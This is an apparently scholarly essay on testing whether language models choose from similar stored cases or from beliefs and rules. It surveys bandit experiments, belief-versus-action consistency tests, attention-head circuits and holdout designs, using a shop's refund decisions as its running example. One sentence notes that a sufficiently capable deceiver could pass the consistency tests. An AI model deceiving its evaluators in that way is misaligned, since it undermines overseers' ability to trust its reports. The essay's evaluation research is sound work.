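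Pape and Kurtz's program sorts objects into two categories, starting with an empty memory. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For each new object, the program scores both categories using the summed formula of case-based decision theory. It takes the remembered trials in which it chose a category, subtracts an aspiration level H from each payoff, multiplies each difference by the similarity between the old object and the new one, and adds up the results. Similarity falls exponentially with the distance between objects. The program picks the category with the higher score, breaks ties at random and stores the result. Pape and Kurtz tried different values of H, the chance of recalling each stored trial and the speed at which the program learns which features matter, running 600 simulations for each combination.

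The program fit one experiment best with an aspiration level of 0.8 and a recall probability of 0.7. With perfect recall, it never made more than ten mistakes, so it learned far faster than people do. The exact shape of the similarity function mattered little as long as similarity fell with distance.

With an aspiration level of 0.8, each satisfied customer in the shop's file is worth 0.2 and each dissatisfied one −0.8. A refund then scores 0.16 and the three other acts score below zero. An act that nobody has tried, such as phoning the customer, scores zero and so ranks second. A tester who fixes the aspiration level at zero could mistake the choice of an untried act for random experimenting.

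Pape and Kurtz describe the fit as close to that of the leading psychological models, which is generous given that the mean squared error over the first 16 blocks was 0.17 in both experiments, while ALCOVE, a neural network that learns from stored exemplars, achieved 0.06 and 0.10. Versions of the program that summed or averaged similarity fitted the average error rates about equally well. But in a few runs with averaging, the program put every object in the same category and stayed at 50% errors, which seemed unlike anything people do. A tester who looks only at a model's average match rate would miss this difference. Pape and Kurtz also say that a good fit does not reveal how a mind works.

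### Language models in bandit tasks

In a *bandit* task, a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own unknown average. The situation never changes, so every past press is equally similar to the next one. The summed formula of case-based decision theory therefore reduces to each button's total payoff, which tends to grow with the number of presses. A player who repeats a frequently pressed button may be adding up payoffs or ignoring them, unless that button pays nothing or loses money.

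In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To measure frequency bias, they wrote histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the button with the highest reward so far. Because the repeated button was also the most recent one, the small model may have been repeating the last action rather than the most common one.

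Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from supervised training on text, and note a similar "copycat" tendency in behaviour cloning. They then trained the 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs. For buttons repeated at most ten times, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions.

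The larger models' main weakness was that they stopped trying new buttons. When allowed to reason briefly before each of 50 presses, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65% of the ten buttons, and the smallest model tried 40%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

Case-based decision theory predicts this greedy behaviour when payoffs exceed the aspiration level, because an untried act scores zero. But a player who expects little from an unknown button and maximises only the expected value of the next press would act the same way, so greediness alone doesn't show whether a model acts from cases or from beliefs.

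In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues gave the largest model room for long reasoning and told it to use the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to each button's average payoff that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made a greedy choice 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. They define a greedy choice as the button with the highest calculated value among those already tried, so it can differ from the right choice only when the right button is untried. The gap is therefore mostly the same failure to explore, even when the model's own calculations favor exploring.

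When every button had been tried at the start, the largest model performed nearly as well as the algorithm, so it could evidently use payoffs once it had seen them. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the results are more useful for deciding what to test in a current system than for predicting how it will behave.

### Fine-tuning on the best actions

A model can also learn to choose actions with high payoffs by imitating a policy that already does so. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned a language model on records in which an *oracle*, a program that had solved each task, chose every action. In the simplest task, an agent can work or recharge. Working earns more when the agent's energy is high but tends to drain that energy, while recharging incurs a small penalty. At test time, the model saw two complete runs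 by the oracle on a new version of the task, then had to output an action without reasoning first. The table gives the share of the best possible reward that each policy failed to earn.

| Steps in the task | Random actions | Examples in the prompt only | After fine-tuning on 3,200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues interpret an attention layer as estimating the *optimal Q-function*. This function gives, for each situation and action, the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. They analyse a single attention layer without the softmax. Its prompt lists M pairs, each with a vector x_i that describes a situation and action and the true Q-value y_i. Trained to predict Q-values, the layer computes

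Q̂(x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i,

where Γ corrects for how the features vary together. This is close to ordinary linear regression. Its error has one part that shrinks as the prompt gets longer and another that shrinks as the training prompts get longer.

Rearranging the terms gives Q̂(x) = (1/M) Σ (xᵀ Γ⁻¹ x_i)·y_i, so a belief about an act's value is here the same number as a sum of past values weighted by a kind of similarity. The layer's estimate has the form of case-based decision theory with similarity over pairs of situation and act, except that these similarities can be negative and the values describe optimal future play, not what actually followed.

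This layer is weak evidence for how the fine-tuned model chooses actions, because the layer receives true Q-values while the language model receives actions and immediate rewards. Measuring how much reward the model earns does not reveal what its attention computes. One result suggests imitation. When the runs in the prompt came from random actions, the loss on five-step tasks stayed at around 20%, compared with 3% when they came from the oracle. Random runs still contain information about payoffs, but their actions are no longer worth copying. The model's unfamiliarity with this kind of prompt could also explain the higher loss. Prompts with bad actions and clearly labelled rewards are an easy way to check whether a fine-tuned model has learned to evaluate acts.

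### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

The fourth predictor assumes the tester knows how much the model values each outcome. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that avoid this assumption. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

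The *sufficiency* test checks whether the stated probability captures all the information the model used to predict the condition. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 60% probability of having the condition, then diagnoses half of them with it. If the condition is more common in the half it diagnosed, its choices used information that the stated probability left out. The *monotonicity* test requires that, as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards actions that are worth more when the condition is present.

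All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the sufficiency test, though often narrowly. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15.2% for Llama-4 Scout and 5.1% for DeepSeek R1. For GPT-5, the average reduction was 4.9% with high reasoning effort and 6.2% with minimal effort, a difference well within the uncertainty. Monotonicity mostly held, and the only clear violation was by Llama on the task about children with fever.

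Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask a broader question: whether one hidden number per case can account for many different answers. They put 16 questions to each of nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fitted

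logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(z) is the log-odds of z, the belief they infer from the model's other answers.

Some of the decisions came in matched sets of three versions. In the first, the prompt told the model to act if the probability exceeded one third. In the second, missing a true case was penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm. In the third, acting was a bet that won 2 points or lost 1. An agent that maximises expected value would make the same choice in all three. A model that gives a probability of 60% but does not take the bet forgoes an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

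For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of them, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as the belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

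Reasoning changes the beliefs a model states. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a tester takes the choice from one run and the probability from another, some of the mismatch between them therefore comes from using two runs. For reasoning models, a better design is to have the model reason once, copy that reasoning into two conversations, and ask for the choice in one and the probability in the other.

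### What a mismatch shows

If a model's stated probabilities are 0.8 for a replacement and 0.5 for a refund but it chooses the refund, those probabilities and the assumed payoffs together predict the wrong choice. The assumed payoffs may be wrong, for instance if the model's choices reflect a larger penalty for an unnecessary replacement. Writing the payoffs into the prompt reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the model may not follow them.

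The stated number may also misreport a belief that does guide choices. Smolin and Wilder found that even weaker models' decisions varied systematically with one inferred number, but the models used different scales to convert that number into stated probabilities and into decisions. Failing the sufficiency test is stronger evidence against the stated probability, because Yamin and colleagues prove that no chooser in a broad class of roughly rational choosers could hold the stated belief and behave that way, whatever its payoffs. A failure means that the choices contain information about the truth that the stated probability lacks. This is evidence that the stated probability is not a full account of the model's beliefs, but hardly any evidence that the model has no beliefs.

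A match between an agent's stated beliefs and its choices is limited evidence that the beliefs guide the choices. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent which reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, and that a sufficiently capable deceiver could pass both tests. A match also doesn't rule out choice from similar cases, because one similarity-weighted average could produce both the stated probability and the decision.

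A tester can examine how a past case affects the choice by editing the case's outcome and checking both the model's choice and its stated probability. In the shop's file, the nearest case is a repair that left the customer dissatisfied. Suppose the tester marks that customer as satisfied and the model starts choosing repairs. If its stated probability for a repair also rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the case may be affecting the choice through a belief about repairs. If the probability stays at 0.4, the case affects the choice in a way that the stated belief does not capture.

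## Tracing the lookup inside a language model

Most of the tests so far need only the model's answers. If the model's weights are public, a tester can also follow a recorded label through the model and find which parts carry it to the answer. This fifth test does so by comparing two runs that differ in one detail.

1. Write two prompts that are identical token for token except in one place, such as the label of one past case.
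2. Run the model on both prompts and store its internal vectors.
3. Run it on one prompt again, but replace the output of one internal part with that part's output from the other prompt. Measure how much of the difference between the two answers this reproduces.
4. Switch off the parts that carried the difference, and compare the result with switching off equally many random parts from the same layers.
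5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on new prompts, since parts chosen for their large effects owe some of those effects to luck.

### Switching parts off and swapping their outputs

For each token in the prompt, a language model keeps a long vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to this vector, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token. An attention head reads from the vectors of other tokens and adds its result to the current token's vector. Other components, called MLPs, work on each token's vector separately. The word "refund" in an old case can therefore affect the decision on a new complaint only through attention heads.

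*Ablation* means switching off part of a model. The tester replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measures how the answer changes. Suppose a model makes "refund" four times as probable as "replacement", but only twice as probable with a certain head switched off. That head accounts for a factor of two, at least while all the other heads are working.

*Activation patching* means copying an internal vector from one run into another. Suppose changing the label of case 3 from "refund" to "replacement" changes the model's decision. The tester runs the model on the refund version, but swaps in one head's output from the replacement version. If the decision moves most of the way towards a replacement, that head carries most of the label's effect.

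Both methods can mislead. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found one group of heads in the small model Pythia-410M that supported the right label and another that suppressed it. Switching off either group changed the model's preference considerably, in opposite directions. Switching off both left it almost unchanged, which on its own would wrongly suggest that none of these heads mattered.

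Patching can also succeed for trivial reasons. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, note that if a tester replaces both the keys (the vectors used for matching) and the values (the vectors passed on) at the changed label in every layer, the model's output will exactly match its output for the other prompt. This happens even in an untrained network with random weights, because the two prompts are otherwise identical. The informative experiments replace only the keys, only the values, or only some of the layers.

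### Induction heads

The simplest known lookup in a language model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Suppose the prompt is

kettle refund toaster replacement kettle

and the model has to continue it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, describe how two attention heads in successive layers do this.

1. At every token, a head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "refund" now also records "kettle", and the vector at "replacement" records "toaster".
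2. At the final "kettle", a head in the later layer searches for a token whose vector records "kettle" in this way. It finds "refund" and raises the score of "refund" as the next word.

Two layers are necessary because the vector at "refund" initially has nothing in common with the vector at the second "kettle". The later head is called an *induction head*. It follows the nearest-neighbour rule with a strict similarity function, in which two items either match or don't. If the new complaint said "boiler" instead of "kettle", this head would have nothing to copy.

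Switching off induction heads can destroy a model's ability to continue such patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences when their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found related heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning and are responsible for tasks such as word-level translation. When they switched off the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

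### Function-vector heads

Some tasks can't be solved by copying. If the examples are "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and the query is "early:", the answer "late" appears nowhere in the prompt. The examples can only show which task to do, and the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in training.

*Function-vector heads* carry a summary of the task to the point where the model answers. Researchers find them using prompts with shuffled labels. An example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) asks for parts of speech. The correct prompt labels "tree" a noun, "run" a verb and "quickly" an adverb, while the shuffled prompt labels them an adverb, a noun and a verb. The researcher runs the model on the shuffled prompt and replaces one head's output with its output from correct prompts. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries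 information about the task.

Adding up the outputs of the strongest such heads gives a *function vector*. When a researcher inserts it into a prompt with no examples, the model often still does the task. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), inserting one raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the abstract pattern ABA from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same size lowered it to 0.5%.

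*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the importance of induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score each head for induction, Yin and Steinhardt repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much the head attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. For the function-vector score, they used the replacement method above with the head's average output on correct prompts. They then switched off the top-scoring heads and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

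The top 2% of heads by each score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But heads that scored high on one measure usually also scored fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could do damage only because some of them also act as function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation of each kind of head without removing any that were in the top 2% of the other kind.

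With this control, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. This gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind had a similar effect. Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

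The two kinds of heads are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one. They also consider that these heads may do several things at once, so their induction scores fall even though they still perform induction. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores, and the second wouldn't predict that removing heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage.

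### A lookup that matches classes

The shop's task, with its labels "refund" and "replacement", is closer to one where the model has to get the answer from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied such tasks in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. One of their prompts has twelve solved examples made of invented words. Here are three of them, followed by the query.

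| Line | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kludom trolom blidom | quil |
| 2 | tratak grodak gridak | zorp |
| 12 | pribom vredom vremom | quil |
| Query | grinom blorom skedom | ? |

Each label appears six times, "quil" after words ending in -om and "zorp" after words ending in -ak, so the answer is "quil". The steps below trace the lookup in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0.

1. About twenty *writer heads* in layers 10 to 23 copy the class of each line to its label. The vector at each "quil" now holds both the label and the fact that it followed -om words.
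2. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that a label has appeared before. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the query, where it opens a *gate* that lets the lookup go ahead.
3. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of the information about the query's class, which here is -om.
4. About ninety *reader heads*, mostly in layers 21 to 29, attend from the end of the query to the labels whose stored class matches and copy those labels. They put more attention on the six instances of "quil" than on the six of "zorp".
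5. Twenty-four *brake heads* in layers 22 to 34 lower the score of the most recent label. In this prompt that is "quil", so they work against the right answer.
6. Later heads and MLPs turn the copied label into a score for the next word, along with a part of the readers' output that reaches the scores directly.

The readers resemble induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Since they are attention heads, each also has the form of kernel regression, though the similarity depends on a class the model has computed.

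### Where the sentence and the label are stored

The evidence for steps 1 and 4 comes from changing a sentence or a label and patching the result. Gao and Gao measure each effect as a change in the *margin*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. A margin of 0 means the two labels are equally probable, 0.7 means the right label is about twice as probable, and 2 means it is about seven times as probable. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B from more than one set of prompts.

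| Change to the prompt | Change in margin | Vectors at the labels that carry most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | Values |
| Give one example a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | Keys |
| Give one example another sentence of its own class | +0.08 | Not applicable |

Swapping the labels changes what the attention heads that read them copy, so the effect goes through the values, while changing a sentence's class changes which labels those heads match, so the effect goes through the keys. In the shop's prompt, patching the keys and values separately would show whether editing an old complaint changes which decisions the model attends to or what it copies from them.

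Patching the readers' outputs gives further evidence. In fresh prompts with six examples, Gao and Gao changed the class of one example's sentence and copied only the outputs of twenty readers into a run on the original prompt. In Qwen3-4B, with rare words as labels, the full change moved the margin by 1.80 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), and the copied outputs alone moved it by 1.08. With short symbols as labels, the full change moved it by 0.95 nats and the copied outputs by 0.54. So close to 60% of the effect of changing a class passed through these twenty heads. The share was 100% in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

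When Gao and Gao switched off twenty readers in Qwen3-4B, the margin on twelve-example prompts fell by 0.74, which was enough to remove the model's preference for the right label. Switching off twenty random heads from the same layers changed the margin by 0.02. Switching off any one reader changed it by at most 0.09, so no single reader was necessary. Someone who switches off heads one at a time could therefore miss the lookup.

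In the broadest check, Gao and Gao kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads working at the end of the query and replaced the outputs of all the others there with typical values. The margin more than doubled, probably because many of the replaced heads work against the right answer. When they kept 189 random heads instead, the margin fell to about zero. This supports the account of how the model reads the stored labels but does not test how it stores them, because every head still worked normally on the examples.

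The result also depends on the choice of typical values. When these were averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. In an earlier version, Gao and Gao had mistakenly taken some replacement values from prompts that used other labels, which shifted results by up to a nat in either direction.

### The gate and the brakes

Attention weights always add up to one, so a reader with nothing to look up still has to attend to something. In these models, it attends to the first token of the prompt, and the gate controls how much attention goes there. When no label has repeated, one of the strongest readers in Qwen3-4B puts 91% of its attention on the first token. Artificially adding the gate signal cut this to 37%.

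This explains why repetition matters so much. Qwen3-4B chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated. For the shop, a prompt with one refund and one replacement may be a poor test of lookup, because the model may hardly use either case.

The gate is the least settled part of the account. Removing Qwen's sixteen repeat detectors eliminated only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. In SmolLM3, removing the corresponding heads raised the margin instead of lowering it. Llama's gate is also much weaker. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

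Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, and their results suggest why a gate exists. When looking up a label was always correct in training, the model learned the lookup but no gate. When they made the correct label unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. Ordinary text rarely contains solved examples, so a language model probably also has to learn when not to copy.

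The brakes compensate for a bias in the readers, which attend more to later examples. Switching off the brakes in Qwen3-4B raised the average margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The compensation is imperfect even with the brakes on. Reordering the examples moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, although these changes averaged zero.

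### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention a reader would give to the matching labels. If N is the number of examples and n the number that match the query, their formula is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c),

where m is the share of attention on matching labels, L is how much higher a matching label scores than a non-matching one, and c stands for the first token and everything else in the prompt. They fitted the constants for each head on twelve-example prompts. The formula then predicted the readers' attention reasonably well on prompts with only one example per class, but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where it overestimated attention to the matching labels in over 90% of heads.

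If L = 2 and c = 20, for example, m is 0.63 with six matching examples out of twelve and should rise to 0.70 with nine out of eighteen. The real heads showed almost no such rise. In one head, the share of attention on matching labels was 18% with six of them and 19% with nine. Extra matching cases mostly shared a fixed amount of attention, so adding more refunds of the same kind to the shop's file may change the decision less than a similarity-weighted vote predicts.

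No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin. Gao and Gao expected that this was why so many heads take part, and that amplifying a few readers could therefore replace the rest. They switched off seventeen of twenty readers and quadrupled the output of the other three, but this recovered only part of the loss, and very little of it when the labels were symbols. The readers apparently carry different information, so a tester can't study three of them and assume the rest do the same thing.

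They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes. Instead, the brakes stayed about the same, and the model came to depend about three times as much on the readers. Fine-tuning on prompts with few examples increased this dependence just as much, so how training produces the brakes remains unknown.

### What counts as similar

Replacing an example's sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08, while replacing it with one from the other class changed the ratio between the two labels' probabilities about eighteenfold. This is the most useful result for predicting a model's choices, because it shows that similarity in these tasks depends on whether the model assigns the example and the query to the same class, not on the words they share.

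In the prompt with invented words, the class is just a shared ending, so that prompt alone would be weak evidence of matching by meaning. Gao and Gao also tested classes defined by topic (animals or food), language, question versus statement, and positive versus negative sentiment. The same kinds of heads did the lookup, although in SmolLM3 and Llama the named heads alone performed worse than the full model.

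A model can match only on a class it computes. However many examples they saw, these models never learned to look up labels by a word's third letter, by whether it had an odd or even number of letters, or by rules about digits. Gao and Gao could not find these classes in the residual stream at the point where the model answers. When they wrote a class signal into both the examples and the query by hand, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. So if the clerk's decisions depend on whether a complaint arrived within thirty days, a small model may have nothing to match on unless the file includes the result for each complaint, such as "late" or "on time".

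When the labels are ordinary words, the model's choice depends on how well each word's meaning fits the query as well as on the examples. With "animal" and "food" as labels, about half of Qwen3-4B's margin came from the examples (2.87) and half from the words' meanings (2.52). Swapping the labels makes the two parts oppose each other, which leaves a margin of only 0.35. In Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the part from the examples grew faster with model size than the part from the meanings, which fits the earlier finding that larger models follow reversed labels more. The shop's labels have meanings too, so the model's answer depends on how well each label seems to fit the refund request as well as on the decisions on file.

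The control with same-class sentences also did not test whether a near-copy of the query has more influence than other examples of its class, because it only replaced one ordinary example with another. DeepSeek's refund decisions suggest that a near-copy can have more influence, since labels on near-copies of the request affected the decisions much more than labels on near-copies of another request. A two-way match such as "game refund or not" would give both sets about the same weight, so DeepSeek probably matches on something finer, such as the particular rule at issue.

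### Function vectors and lookup

Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads hardly matter, while Gao and Gao describe in-context learning as retrieval by induction-like heads. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yin and Steinhardt's induction score uses repeated random tokens. Heads that match classes could score low on it and would then not count as induction heads. Gao and Gao's result on Llama supports this reading, since the model's margin rose by about a nat when they switched off the sixteen heads that scored highest on a similar test.

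The tasks also differ. A function vector for "give the opposite" works for any query because the model learned the opposites in training. With "quil" and "zorp", a summary that is the same for every query can't produce the right label unless it specifies which word goes with which class. Function vectors are probably most useful when the examples indicate a task the model has already learned, and lookup when the examples supply the answers. A shop that pastes in twenty decisions may be relying on both.

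There is also direct evidence that function vectors are built from individual examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from each example by letting the model's final token attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the whole prompt, with an average R² of at least 0.875. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples had most of the same effect as inserting the function vector.

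The weights in this sum do not seem to depend much on similarity to the query. Wang and colleagues used one fixed weight for each position in the prompt and still got a close match, although each example's vector could reflect the query. With ordinary examples, the relevant heads mainly attended to later positions. When some examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to those that fitted only one, especially if the examples could also attend to one another. This gives one reason why Bertsch and colleagues found that examples need other examples nearby. A case can therefore influence the answer by making the task clear, even if it isn't much like the new complaint.

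Even a complete function vector needs other heads to turn it into an answer. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, accuracy on the ABA pattern rose to 86%, but only to 13% when the researchers also switched off a later group of heads that read the signal. Lookup and task summaries may share some later stages.

Both accounts also include heads that suppress the correct answer. In three Pythia models, Wang switched off the suppressing heads among candidate function-vector heads and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. But some of those models started barely above chance (one rose from 54.6% to 61.4%), and a group of heads that suppressed the right answer on one task supported it on another. These heads may therefore differ in kind from the heads that suppress the answer in Qwen. The copy-favouring heads in the made-up-word task never accounted for most of the copying there, which is another reason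 not to expect one mechanism for all copying.

### Using the circuit to test other models

Researchers have traced the full circuit only for short sentences with two possible labels and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts in Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the heads they had identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B still did most of the lookup after instruction tuning. They did not study written policies, long cases or models as large as those many companies use. The heads that do each job also differed between the three models, so a tester can't use a list of heads from Qwen to choose which ones to switch off in Llama.

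If a model's weights are not public, the shop can still use the circuit to choose test prompts. It can replace one past complaint with a differently worded one of the same kind, then with one of another kind, keeping the label the same each time. It can also compare a prompt that has one refund and one replacement with a prompt that has two of each, and it can move a refund to the end of the file. A model that uses this kind of lookup should react much more when the kind of complaint changes than when only the wording does, and it should rely more on the labels once they repeat. Its reaction to the last label is harder to predict, because the readers and the brakes have opposite effects.

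## Holding out part of the training data

The shop can delete a case from a prompt in seconds. If it has instead fine-tuned a model on 10,000 old complaints, the cases are stored in the weights, and the only sure way to remove one is to retrain the model without it. The sixth test retrains the model without a whole group of similar cases. The model should then fail on complaints like those removed if it relies on similar cases, but not if it has learned a rule from the rest of the file.

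1. Pick a region by the facts of the cases, such as late complaints about kettles, and remove every case in it from the training set.
2. Train one copy of the model on the rest, and another after removing equally many cases at random from the whole file.
3. Compare the two copies on late kettle complaints that neither has seen.
4. Check whether errors become more common towards the middle of the region, where the nearest remaining case is furthest away.
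5. Repeat with other regions and other random seeds.

### Why a random split hides reliance on nearby cases

Engineers usually hold out test cases at random. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) used simple sums in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* to show what random selection misses. Each case is a pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and their sum, so the cases form a grid with similar cases close together. The sketch shows the part of the grid where both numbers run from 47 to 53, with an x marking each held-out sum.

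```
Random split        Left-out square

. . x . . . .       . . . . . . .
. . . . . x .       . . . . . . .
x . . . . . .       . . x x x . .
. . . x . . x       . . x x x . .
. x . . . . .       . . x x x . .
. . . . x . .       . . . . . . .
. . x . . . x       . . . . . . .
```

On the left, 50 + 50 is missing from the training data, but 49 + 51 and 51 + 49 are present and have the same answer, so a model could get 50 + 50 right by copying the answer from a neighbour. On the right, those two neighbours are missing as well.

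The real square was larger, running from 40 to 60 in each direction and holding 441 of the 10,000 sums, so the nearest training sums equal to 100 were 39 + 61 and 61 + 39. In a random split with 70% of the sums for training, the chance that all eight neighbours of a test sum are also held out is 0.3⁸, or less than 1 in 15,000. A perfect score on such a split therefore can't distinguish a model that adds from one that copies.

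### Holes in the left-out squares

Hu and colleagues call their design *Leave-Square-Out*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2-medium (355 million) on five tasks: ordinary addition, addition in base 9, addition modulo 113, the formula a + 2b + 3, and word problems that give the number of heads and legs on a farm and ask how many rabbits and chickens there are. With random splits, the models got every test case right. With a square left out, they still trained on more than 95% of the cases, but within the square they answered correctly near the edge and wrongly towards the middle.

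The holes appeared wherever the researchers placed the square. GPT-2 still had holes after the researchers balanced how often each number occurred and after they extended the range to 499. When the square was only 10 wide, GPT-2 had no hole in addition, as one would expect if every sum in the square still had a close enough neighbour.

A small transformer trained on addition modulo 59 also made errors in the region left out of its training data. Earlier researchers had found that such networks learn a systematic method that represents numbers as angles. The network got every case right when it trained on a random 80% of them, but not when it trained on 92% with a square block of cases missing. Whether a network learns a general method may therefore depend on which cases it sees, as well as on how many.

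The results for larger models are less uniform. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on base-9 addition, got 30.2% right inside the held-out square, compared with 92% on a random split. GPT-3.5, which was already pretrained, got 97.5% right inside a much larger square that held 18.5% of the data. It got 99.99% right on the training sums and 99.98% on a random split. Hu and colleagues count this as case-based reasoning too. But even with that much data held out, accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points, so I would not predict GPT-3.5's answers from nearby cases alone.

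These results date from 2024, and the models tested are now old. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *FANformer* and report that building sine and cosine functions into a transformer's attention reduced the holes. No one seems to have published a repeat on the large models of 2026, so a team would have to run the test itself.

### When the hole removes more than neighbours

Leaving out a region can also remove every example of a step that the rule needs. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out each column of a sum before giving the answer. The sums it got wrong then formed triangles along the lines where a column starts to carry. The model could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Every sum with this step was inside the left-out square. The failure shows that the model had not learned to add a carry in general, but it is poor evidence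 that the model relied on nearby sums.

The same problem probably affects one of the Llama results. In a version with larger numbers, Llama mostly failed when both numbers had 4 as their hundreds digit. In base 9, it correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388 but gave 500 for 400 + 400, where the answer is 800. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to reliance on close cases. But the square they held out contained every pair of numbers that both have 4 as their hundreds digit, so Llama had never been trained on two 4s in that column, although it had been trained on a 4 with a 3. The missing digit pair explains the difference better than distance does, because 400 comes directly after 388 in base 9 and the two sums are therefore almost equally far from the nearest training case.

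Missing digit pairs don't explain the holes in GPT-2's accuracy when the model gave answers directly. A missing pair of 4s in the tens column would affect 41 + 41 as much as 44 + 44, but GPT-2's accuracy depended on how far a problem was from the edge of the held-out region.

For the shop, leaving out every complaint from days 25 to 35 would be the worst choice. The remaining cases would fit a limit of 28 or 33 days as well as one of 30, so even a perfect rule-learner could fail. Leaving out late complaints about kettles is better, because complaints about toasters and other products still show where the limit is. The nearest remaining kettle complaints were made on time and refunded, so a learner that copies cases about the same product would give a refund where the rule would not.

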